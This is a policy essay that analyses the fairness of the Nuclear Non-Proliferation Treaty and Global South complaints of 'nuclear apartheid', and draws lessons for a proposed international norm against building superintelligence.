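# Fairness, double standards and Global South views of norms that restrict strategic technology

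## The nuclear bargain and the proposed norm against superintelligence

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may have nuclear weapons, and all other members have promised never to acquire any. In return, the five promised to negotiate on disarmament, and all members promised to share the civilian uses of nuclear technology. Many members, most of them developing countries, think the five have not kept their side of the bargain.

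That quarrel is now relevant to a proposed norm against building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable for states or companies to do, whether or not it is written into law. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Some use nuclear rules as a model to adapt, while others cite the same history as a warning about agreements that lock in one country's lead.

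### What each class of state promised

Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five nuclear-weapon states may build, and the ban on assistance in Article I covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states.

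Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. All parties to the treaty must also require safeguards when they supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material or specialised equipment. Nothing comparable applies to the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a guide by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament.

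When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto. NTI lists six states that the board has found in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

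Article IV of the NPT protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they keep to Articles I and II. Members that can help others do this also promise to, with due regard for developing areas. Uranium enrichment is the difficult case because the same machines can enrich uranium for power reactors and for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a few per cent for most power reactors and typically about ninety per cent for a bomb. On 6 December 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna argued that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument sets a ceiling of 3 per cent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The mission is right about the NPT, whose text does not mention enrichment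 levels. But the right in Article IV holds only for members that honour Article II, and the United States and others doubt that Iran does.

Article VI obliges every member, the five included, to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

Article IX(3) separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested in 1964, but India did not test until 1974. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, after the cutoff, so no other state could become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by testing. Members cannot easily change the date, because an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state. A state that built nuclear weapons too late to qualify can join only if it gives them up. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling a small arsenal.

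Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it alone makes that judgement. The article also required the members to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force in 1970 and decide by majority whether to extend it for a fixed time or indefinitely. They made it permanent on 11 May 1995, according to a note at the end of the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

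Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003, is the only member to have left, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Reflections on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The legal status of that withdrawal is unsettled. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190 members, while those who still include North Korea count 191. Iran may also leave, as its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

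### Hierarchy and hypocrisy

People who call the NPT unfair may be objecting to hierarchy, where the rules themselves give some states rights that others lack. Or they may be objecting to hypocrisy, where a state demands that others follow a rule or keep a promise but does not do so itself.

The Security Council veto is an example of hierarchy without hypocrisy. The UN Charter openly gives the veto to five states, and they never promised to surrender it, so a permanent member that uses it is not breaking its word, even if the arrangement is unjust. The Soviet Union's germ weapons were an example of hypocrisy without hierarchy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids such weapons to every member on the same terms, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member and one of the convention's three official depositaries.

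Critics accuse the NPT of both hierarchy and hypocrisy. The hierarchy is written into the treaty through its cut-off date and safeguards that bind only one class of states. The charge of hypocrisy rests on Article VI. Critics argue that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states neglect their own promise to disarm while insisting that everyone else keep the promise to abstain. After the treaty's 2022 review conference, SIPRI judged that the five had done "very little by way of concrete steps" towards disarmament. *Disarmament in Retreat*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, finds that trust is declining across Latin America, Asia and Africa while the nuclear powers modernise their arsenals. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* reports that much of the developing world sees the treaty's troubles as overwhelmingly about justice and fairness, more than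 about the illicit programmes of particular states.

In this treaty the two faults, the hierarchy and the broken promise, are hard to separate because, on the critics' reading, the five nuclear-weapon states promised to end the hierarchy. Breaking that promise to disarm turns a ranking that many members took to be temporary into a lasting one, whereas breaking a promise about reactor sales, for example, would have left the two classes as the drafters set them up.

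Some accusations of double standards fit neither description. In November 2026 the Iranian spokesman Esmaeil Baqaei accused the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, of targeting Iran while ignoring Israel's refusal to join the NPT, according to Press TV's *‘Unmistakable double standard’* (2026). Israel never signed the treaty, so it is not breaking an NPT promise, and the treaty gives it no privileges. Iran is objecting to enforcement, which is a matter of procedural justice: fairness in how rules are made, applied and enforced. The complaint is plainly self-interested, coming two months after the IAEA's board reported Iran for its own breaches, but it has some force. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran and some other states protested at the conference that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked safeguarded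 facilities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. A state that accepts inspections might reasonably expect others to take that into account when they decide whether to bomb it.

That conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Wan thinks this dispute is too convenient an explanation for the lack of agreement, given the draft's shortcomings.

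### Whose complaint it is

Much of the criticism comes from the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries do not share a single view, and their positions under the nuclear rules differ greatly. India has nuclear weapons but tested its first device after the treaty's cut-off date. It has never joined the treaty and has long called it discriminatory. Brazil is a member without nuclear weapons that enriches uranium for its own reactors, so it has a direct stake in how others read Article IV. Many other developing countries have no nuclear industry, so inspections are little burden to them and a new limit on enrichment would take away nothing they now use.

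Most of these states negotiate at NPT meetings through the Non-Aligned Movement, which can hide their disagreements. According to NTI, the movement was unwilling in 2010 to accept language that would have made the Additional Protocol universal. That agreement gives inspectors wider access. The movement nominated Iran as one of the 35 vice-presidents of the 2026 conference, over lengthy American objections. But the Arms Control Association reported that during the four-week conference Iran traded sharp rebuttals with Gulf Arab states, which are also developing countries and are within range of Iranian missiles.

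### What the AI norm would forbid

A norm against bids for superintelligence would forbid any deliberate attempt to build it. The norm has to cover attempts as well as finished systems, because it will already have failed once someone has built a superintelligence. It would apply to every state and company, including those now in the lead, with no list of permitted holders. Everyone could still use AI well below that level for ordinary purposes.

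It is less clear how early in development the prohibition should begin. If it covered only projects that evidently aim at superintelligence, a developer could escape it by describing the aim differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt, would presume that unauthorised development beyond set limits is a bid for superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. The draft forbids superintelligence to every member, but members would not have equal power over how the ban is applied, because five of the fifteen seats on the executive council are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

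Governments could also uphold the norm without a treaty. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the great powers' ability to attack one another's AI infrastructure deters each of them from pursuing superintelligence. Most developing countries could not take part in this kind of enforcement because they lack the ability to carry out such attacks.

### Existing holders and future ones

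The most important difference between the two cases is timing. When diplomats wrote the NPT, five states already had the bomb. Those states were unlikely to sign a treaty that required them to disarm at once, and the cut-off date reflected a fact that the other members could not change. No state or company is known to have superintelligence, so a norm adopted now would not have to exempt existing holders or require anyone to give up a system they already had.

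For this reason, several of the studies in Hatz's review compare AI today with the period between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Physicists then knew that a bomb was possible in theory, and some, including Leó Szilárd, tried to keep the research secret, with limited success at best. Once one state had the weapon, bargaining became much harder. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

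The charge of hypocrisy made against nuclear states, that they keep weapons they forbid to others, does not yet apply to superintelligence because no one has built it. It would apply as soon as one state or company did, and any norm agreed after that would face the same problem as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even though nobody has superintelligence, the parties are not equals. A few countries and companies have far more compute (the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models) than everyone else, so a rule that stopped everyone today would stop them at different stages. Two other differences weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, which is why Article IX(3) could use one as its test, but no event so clear marks the arrival of superintelligence, which developers may approach gradually. Critics of the analogy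 also stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has one use, so a limit meant for superintelligence could also hold back a country's growth or medical research if the drafters set it too low.

There are four main views of restrictions like these. Some people think they serve mainly to keep strong states ahead, whatever their drafters intend. Others accept an unequal rule for a time, provided the privileged states are really ending the inequality. Supporters of a universal ban want the same prohibition to bind every state. Defenders of unequal restraint answer that everyone is safer when fewer states hold a dangerous technology. Some of them also doubt that the inequality is unfair, and Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* refers to the NPT's "supposed unfairness".

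## The view that restrictions keep strong states ahead

India helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty but then refused to sign it. Its officials have made the fullest case that the treaty serves the states that already had nuclear weapons. Iran later borrowed their language, Pakistan used the same argument against India, and some South Asian writers now apply it to AI.

### India's refusal to sign

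In 1965 the UN General Assembly accepted five principles for a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, proposed by India and seven other non-aligned states. Two of these were that the treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states and that it should be a step towards disarmament. India thought the draft that the United States and the Soviet Union then wrote met neither principle. It barred new states from acquiring nuclear weapons but let existing holders build more, which diplomats call vertical proliferation. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly supported the draft by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 states that abstained. India called the disarmament clause an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", according to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives from IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi.

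The comparison with apartheid arose in those negotiations over nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, not over nuclear weapons. India wanted the right to set off such explosions itself. The United States thought it too dangerous to let more countries have the devices, and offered to provide the explosions as a commercial service. In 1967 and 1968 India's delegation dismissed this as "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly".

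In private, Indian officials made much the same objection. P.N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, advised her in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968) that the treaty discriminated by subjecting non-nuclear states to inspection and exempting the others. He wrote that India had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", though he thought it neither necessary nor desirable to have them. He also told the delegation to vote for any amendment that strengthened disarmament, and then to explain that it did not go far enough for India to sign. He thought it "safe to predict" that no amendment would go far enough.

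IDSA concludes from this and two related papers that the government had already decided to stay out of the treaty, and used the language of disarmament to cover its national interest, including the option of building a bomb. On 11 April 1968 another official, M.A. Husain, had advised against presenting China's nuclear weapons as the main reason for refusing, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering India more security guarantees. Husain also thought the complaint about vertical proliferation was weak, because most negotiators understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new states. He still wanted India to keep making it, to "justify our decision not to sign NPT".

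These papers count against the view that India acted on principle alone, but they do not settle whether the treaty was unfair, because a government can have selfish reasons for making a correct complaint. Haksar also made the point about discrimination in a top-secret note, where he had no foreign audience to impress.

### Who has spoken of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He counted both the five nuclear-weapon states and America's allies as privileged, since American weapons protected the allies. In his view, only Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international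 nuclear apartheid".

Singh's map oversimplified by placing all the Americas under American nuclear protection. Latin American states had set up their own nuclear-weapon-free zone before the NPT opened for signature, and African states had agreed to one by 1996. Much of the developing world had therefore sought security by keeping nuclear weapons out, and did not share India's wish for a deterrent.

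Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, also used the phrase. In his memoirs, he saw little hope for non-proliferation in a world "structured by the rules of nuclear apartheid", as Nina Tannenwald recounts in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Dhanapala wanted the treaty to last, so his use of the phrase is harder to dismiss as an excuse for building a bomb.

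Iran is easier to suspect. Its foreign minister denounced "nuclear apartheid" in 2005, according to the headline of DefenceTalk's *Iranian FM Denounces Nuclear Apartheid* (2005). Its ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, accused the United States, France and Britain of secretly supplying favoured countries while denying peaceful technology to countries like Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects intrusive nuclear inspections as unfair in view of Israel*. In December 2010 he also called a nuclear fuel bank "nuclear apartheid", according to CNN's *Iran calls fuel bank 'nuclear apartheid'* (2010). The IAEA's board had just approved the bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose commercial supplies failed.

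Soltanieh objected that the bank would infringe on states' own fuel production. This misdescribed the bank, since a country could buy from it without giving up enrichment. The Hindu reported that Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, even endorsed the idea on condition that Iran host a principal branch. But only countries that complied with IAEA rules could buy from the bank, which excluded Iran, as Iran Times reported in *IAEA creates uranium fuel bank — but not for Iran*.

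### The argument and its premises

Put together, the case against the treaty runs like this:

1. All states have an equal right to security.
2. The NPT lets five states have nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest, on the basis of a date.
3. The five have kept their weapons.
4. So the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons serves the five.

Few governments would deny an equal right to security, but it is unclear what the right entitles a state to. Singh thought that either of two very different outcomes would satisfy it, universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, and in practice he took the second to include an Indian bomb. A right to security also does not obviously include a right to a particular weapon. Pakistan tested its own devices 15 days after India's last test, so India then had a proven deterrent, but so did its neighbour. Even before Pakistan tested, the Indian journalist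 Praful Bidwai warned in *India has shot itself in the head* (1998) that the governing party had made the country less safe.

The treaty's text plainly gives states unequal rights, and the cut-off date was especially bad for India because China, which had attacked it in 1962, tested its bomb in time to qualify. Other states' rules still affected India even though it never joined the treaty and, on one view, therefore lost nothing by it. Singh himself stressed that the 1998 tests broke no agreement, but he complained that the negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban had made its entry into force depend on India and 43 other states, which he regarded as coercion. Suppliers of nuclear technology also refused to trade with India for decades.

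None of the five has disarmed, though the United States and Russia have scrapped most of their Cold War stocks. Singh thought the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 made matters worse by legitimising the existing arsenals for good. He wrote that India could otherwise have settled for being able to build a bomb without openly building one.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow, because the five can gain from the norm without everyone else losing. A state that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours give them up too, and Tannenwald accepts that most states still see non-proliferation as in their national interest. The premises better support the claim that the five gain more, since they get the same protection from new nuclear powers as everyone else and also have a deterrent. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, said that states with nuclear weapons are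 "buying insurance against attack". This unequal gain is a serious complaint about distributive justice, or fairness in how benefits and burdens are shared, but someone who makes that complaint can still want the norm to survive.

### Export rules written by the exporters

The states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on what nuclear material and equipment they will export, and on what conditions. The group formed mainly in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. It is separate from the NPT, and countries outside the group have no vote on its rules. Müller (2013), in *Stability of the NPT Hinges on Justice*, lists the exclusion of developing countries from such "exporter clubs" as a matter of procedural justice, distinct from how much nuclear assistance they receive.

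Harald Müller, who then ran the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, also says that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 turned the group's rules into universal law. This slightly overstates its effect, because the 2004 resolution obliges every state to maintain effective export controls but does not adopt the group's list of conditions. Even so, the Council's fifteen members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, imposed a duty on all other states.

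One argument for clubs is that exporters compete for sales, and common conditions stop any of them from winning orders by demanding less of buyers. If every customer could veto the conditions, there might be none. Müller credits the group with reducing the risk of such a race to the bottom, but he also thinks the resentment has done harm. Western states settled their own quarrel over American export controls, and the settlement produced stronger rules. The same quarrel between the West and the Non-Aligned Movement has almost completely blocked further tightening, such as making wider inspections compulsory. He expects that inviting a few more countries into the clubs will help only partly and that states will eventually have to negotiate global rules on transfers.

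Countries without enrichment plants also suspect that the exporters will keep adding conditions. In an agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Many non-proliferation specialists would like other countries to accept the same terms, while states that already enrich could continue. Tannenwald writes that to countries without the technology, this looks like the "haves" pulling up the drawbridge. A Brazilian delegate at an NPT meeting urged members to "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes. South Korea, a rich country and close American ally, also thought it unfair that the United States accepted enrichment and reprocessing in Japan but not in South Korea.

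### The exception for India

For thirty years the United States did not sell nuclear material or reactors to countries outside the NPT. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to sell them to India, on condition that India separate its civil and military nuclear facilities and put all the civil ones under safeguards. ElBaradei, then still head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more of India's facilities under inspection.

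The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree, because its guidelines ruled out such sales. It gave India an exception in September 2008, and the United States and India concluded their agreement the same year.

India gained access to foreign fuel and reactors without joining the NPT. It kept its nuclear weapons and could build more at military sites that would not be inspected. Imported fuel for power stations could also leave more of India's own uranium for bombs.

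The suppliers exempted India from their own rule that a customer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Article III of the NPT is less strict. It allows exports to a state like India as long as safeguards cover the exported material, so a lawyer could defend the sales under the treaty. The political damage was greater, because a state that had refused to join the treaty now had both nuclear weapons and civil nuclear trade, a combination that the treaty allows to only five of its members.

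Pakistan asked for the same exception as India and did not get it. It then blocked negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. The Conference works by consensus, so one member can stop it. A Pakistani delegate blamed the "discriminatory waiver" for India, which he said would widen the gap between the two countries' stockpiles. Whatever Pakistan's other motives, a ban on new production would leave old stocks in place, so the state with less material would stay behind. India, which had said in 1998 that it was ready to join those negotiations, had itself objected thirty years earlier to a rule that would preserve a rival's lead.

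Tannenwald writes that many non-nuclear states took the deal as proof that the West cares more about who owns nuclear weapons than about the weapons themselves. Defenders can point out that India had broken no NPT promise, whereas Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and A.Q. Khan, the best-known scientist in Pakistan's weapons programme, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These are good reasons to treat the countries differently, but they do not explain why the United States dropped a thirty-year practice in 2005. Tannenwald argues that Washington wanted business for its nuclear industry and closer strategic ties with India. The critics are largely right about this case, but they would be wrong to conclude that friendship always decides the outcome, since the United States had refused India for three decades and was still refusing South Korea.

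### Whether India's complaint faded

Some of the harshest critics of India's conduct were South Asian. Bidwai contrasted India's 1998 nuclear tests with the universal grounds on which it had rejected the NPT in 1968. Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, ridiculed the idea that the Indian bomb was a blow against nuclear apartheid, and recalled India's doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". After reports in 2008 that India would like to join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, an article in CounterPunch (2008) said this made "a complete mockery of its earlier principled stand".

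India said its position had not changed. In an August 2006 speech to parliament, quoted in a paper from the Global Security Institute, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh called India's commitment to non-discriminatory global disarmament "unwavering". India would not join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state or accept safeguards on all its facilities until that disarmament happened. Singh had said a year earlier, in the month Bush announced the deal, that universal disarmament would remain a core concern "in the long run".

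He was right on paper, since India had long asked for either disarmament or equal treatment and had now received some equal treatment. The last part of Jaswant Singh's 1998 article is headed "Join the Club". But the deal required no disarmament from the five nuclear-weapon states and did nothing for the other countries they had left out. India accepted a better place in the hierarchy, which should not satisfy a government that objects to hierarchy as such.

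### The charge carried over to AI

In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a July 2026 essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Zeeshan Ahmad (2026) compares American AI exports to the civil nuclear technology that the United States offered other countries in the 1950s under its own conditions. Ahmad writes that Pakistan, which later faced decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme, learned that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". Ahmad sees the same pattern in AI. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them within months in return for a share of the revenue. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems that universities and companies abroad were already using.

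Ahmad's complaint resembles the one about supplier clubs, because in both cases a few exporters set the conditions and can change them at will. It also applies to the enforcement of a ban on superintelligence. If enforcement depended on controlling chips, the main supplier could make exceptions for countries it favors, as the nuclear suppliers did for India. The complaint is not an argument against the ban itself if the ban also binds the United States, because it would then take away the most valuable thing Washington might otherwise ration.

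Writing in the Deccan Herald, Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation in India presents India's emphasis on the Global South as an attempt to avoid "AI Colonialism". He draws this lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he says excluded the Global South and promoted "nuclear apartheid". His account of the history is imprecise, since nearly all developing countries joined the treaty.

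Other writers in India draw different lessons from the same history. *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026), named after the founder of India's nuclear programme, blames India's nuclear isolation by the mid-1970s partly on the country's own misreading of geopolitics. China and South Korea started later but built competitive reactor industries while India's programme stagnated. The paper concludes that defiance harmed India, and that the country should work with American AI companies while building its own capacity. *Global AI framework*, a 2025 column in The Pioneer, goes further and recommends the NPT as a model for governing AI. Ajay Kumar, in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), wants rules that tighten as AI systems become more capable, and compares them to safety requirements for nuclear material. He also insists that the United States and China "cannot write the rules for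 everyone".

Governments seem to use the nuclear comparison less than columnists do. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks from eleven governments in September 2026, including India, Nigeria and South Africa. None of the passages it quotes mentions the NPT. Pakistan's foreign minister came closest in substance when he warned that slowing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Brazil and African states have often criticised the nuclear order, but those who explicitly extend that criticism to AI appear to be mostly Indian and Pakistani commentators.

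Some who hold this view support restrictions on AI and want to avoid repeating the design of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, calls for a temporary pause in frontier AI development, with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. He wants India to demand wider access to AI in exchange, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

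In 2025 Sundeep Waslekar, head of the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed an "inverse NPT". Under the plan, described in Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, every country would accept the same compute ceiling of 10^28 arithmetic operations to train a model and 10^21 to run it. The ceiling would initially last ten years, with reviews every five. By Waslekar's figures it is 100,000 times what India's language models then used, so it would restrict a handful of American and Chinese companies long before it restricted anyone in India. This reverses the NPT, which placed its tightest limits on states without nuclear weapons. But a high ceiling does little for a country that cannot afford the chips, and Waslekar expects a lack of capital, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back before the ceiling does. He therefore also proposes an internationally governed research laboratory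 and training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa.

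## The view that inequality is acceptable only while it is being ended

Most developing countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India refused to do. Like India, they call it unequal, but they say they accepted the inequality because the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed to end it. Indonesia made this argument at the 2026 review conference in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). It said that making the treaty permanent did not "in any way imply the indefinite possession" of nuclear arsenals.

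Some richer countries agree. Ireland and New Zealand belong to the New Agenda Coalition along with Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa, and in 2024 the group called the lack of progress on disarmament since 1995 "deeply troubling".

### Why an unequal rule can be legitimate

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the fullest version of this view in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. She argues that international rules can place different obligations on different states if the difference has a principled basis. The NPT needs a good basis because states normally claim an equal right to defend themselves, and the disarmament bargain provides it. She expects that the inequality would lose its legitimacy if it came to rest on "the naked self-interest of the powerful few".

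She uses "legitimacy" to mean a general belief that a rule is proper and ought to be obeyed. Her argument is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will believe, and someone could accept it and still think the treaty is fair.

Tannenwald gives two reasons why the inequality has to end. The first is that the five nuclear-weapon states promised to end it. If that were the only reason, the other members could release them from the promise in return for something else, such as security guarantees or cheap reactors. The second reason is that states are sovereign equals, so a lasting difference in their rights of self-defence is wrong whatever anyone promised. The Non-Aligned Movement seems to hold this stricter position, since it says that even possessing nuclear weapons is inconsistent with humanitarian law.

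Müller (2013) makes a similar argument in *The State of the NPT in 2013* but describes two inequalities. He writes that members without nuclear weapons have fewer rights than the five nuclear-armed members, and that the prospect of disarmament makes this easier to accept. They also compare themselves with the nuclear-armed states that never joined, and the promise that everyone will eventually join makes that inequality easier to accept. He thought most of these outsiders were treated better than members, and gave India's nuclear deal as an example.

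### Transforming the world or managing it

Tannenwald says that non-nuclear states thought they were joining a "transformation regime", which would lead to a disarmed world. They now think they belong to a "status quo regime", which manages the existing distribution of nuclear weapons in the interests of the states that have them.

A transformation regime and a status quo regime could have the same written rules. In both, inspectors would visit Brazil's reactors and the Security Council would punish cheating, to stop new nuclear powers from appearing. Only in a transformation regime would the existing nuclear powers disarm in the meantime. Members can therefore agree on what the treaty's text requires of them today and still disagree about the treaty's purpose.

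At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Non-Aligned Movement said the treaty was also about disarming the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The American delegation said in its closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ...", according to Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*. The title does mention only non-proliferation, but Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

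### Protection, enforcement and inspection

Tannenwald lists four grievances, the first of which is unequal access to security. Like Jaswant Singh in 1998, she contrasts the nuclear powers and the allies they protect, such as NATO members, with all other states, which must rely on norms, law and morality. Singh used this contrast to defend India's bomb. The Non-Aligned Movement instead wants a binding, unconditional promise that nobody will use nuclear weapons against states without them, but in April 2026 it reported "no tangible progress" on this.

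The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, by Rauf's estimate, and pilots from those countries train to deliver them. NATO governments reply that this protection gives allies like Germany less reason to build their own weapons. They may be right, but they largely concede the grievance by implying that a threatened country needs more than the treaty to feel safe, when most members have only the treaty.

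The next grievance is that members can enforce non-proliferation but not disarmament, which no institution even monitors. In 2026 the conference president proposed a much weaker measure than enforcement. Each of the five nuclear powers would answer questions about its national report in its own session at review conferences, and the UN's disarmament office would collect questions beforehand (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). A day later, the president's final draft limited the sessions to the next review cycle, dropped the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary" (Elbahtimy, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). Members never adopted even this weaker version. The difficulty of forcing a nuclear power to disarm, especially through a Security Council where it has a veto, does not explain why the five would avoid answering questions in public.

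Non-nuclear states also object that safeguards are voluntary for the five, and that inspectors visit only a tiny fraction of the five's facilities. On 4 May 2026, in another Non-Aligned Movement statement, Indonesia called on the five to accept safeguards on all their facilities. This is the least persuasive of the four grievances, because the treaty already allows the five to have the weapons that safeguards are meant to prevent. Tannenwald herself regards inspections in the five as mostly symbolic. But inspections cost money and can expose commercial secrets, so the nuclear industries of non-nuclear states carry a burden that some of their competitors avoid. The movement also wants inspectors to verify that material removed from warheads is never used in warheads again. That would be more useful, since it would show whether cuts were permanent.

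### The right to enrich uranium

Tannenwald's remaining grievance concerns Article IV, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Members disagree about whether this includes a right to make their own reactor fuel. Many arms-control specialists want to stop enrichment from spreading and would offer countries access to fuel banks in return. Non-nuclear members have already given up weapons, and this would mean giving up enrichment too. When Argentina recommissioned an old enrichment plant, its president, Cristina Kirchner, said she was restoring "a right that we should never have renounced".

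Besides the five nuclear-weapon states, Tannenwald counted six NPT members that were enriching uranium in 2013: Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and Iran. A ban on new plants would let most of them continue, creating another group privileged by when its members started, much as the 1967 cut-off did for weapons. No one has promised that the present enrichers will stop. If inequality is acceptable only while it is ending, this new restriction is harder to justify than the original one. Multinational control of every plant could solve the problem, but Müller found that non-aligned members also opposed multinational fuel arrangements.

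Diplomats argued over Article IV again on 18 May 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). The draft copied the treaty's wording, which says that peaceful use must conform with Articles I and II. Australia, Japan and Britain wanted the draft to require conformity with the whole treaty, including the safeguards required by Article III. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, objected to any new "conditionality", and Brazil and the Philippines also wanted to keep the original words. Developing countries were not united, however, as Cameroon and Cuba asked for a reference to Article III. An exporter could later cite the change as a reason to refuse a sale, even though almost all of these states already accept safeguards.

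Close allies of the United States also complain, as South Korea did about Japan being treated better. South Korea had given up enrichment in a nuclear agreement with Washington in the 1970s. When the two governments tried to renew it in 2013, the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". The agreement they reached in 2015 still withheld consent to enrichment, but it set up a joint commission that could approve it up to 20 per cent, according to Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. In November 2025 the White House said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment. Talks have effectively stalled since an initial meeting in early June 2026 because of delays in South Korea's promised investments in the United States, as Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*.

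The resentment grew in July 2026, when Washington agreed a deal that could reportedly have allowed an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. President Trump threw the deal into doubt a day later by requiring Saudi recognition of Israel. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) contrasted South Korea, which had accepted wider inspections in 2004, with Saudi Arabia, which still had not.

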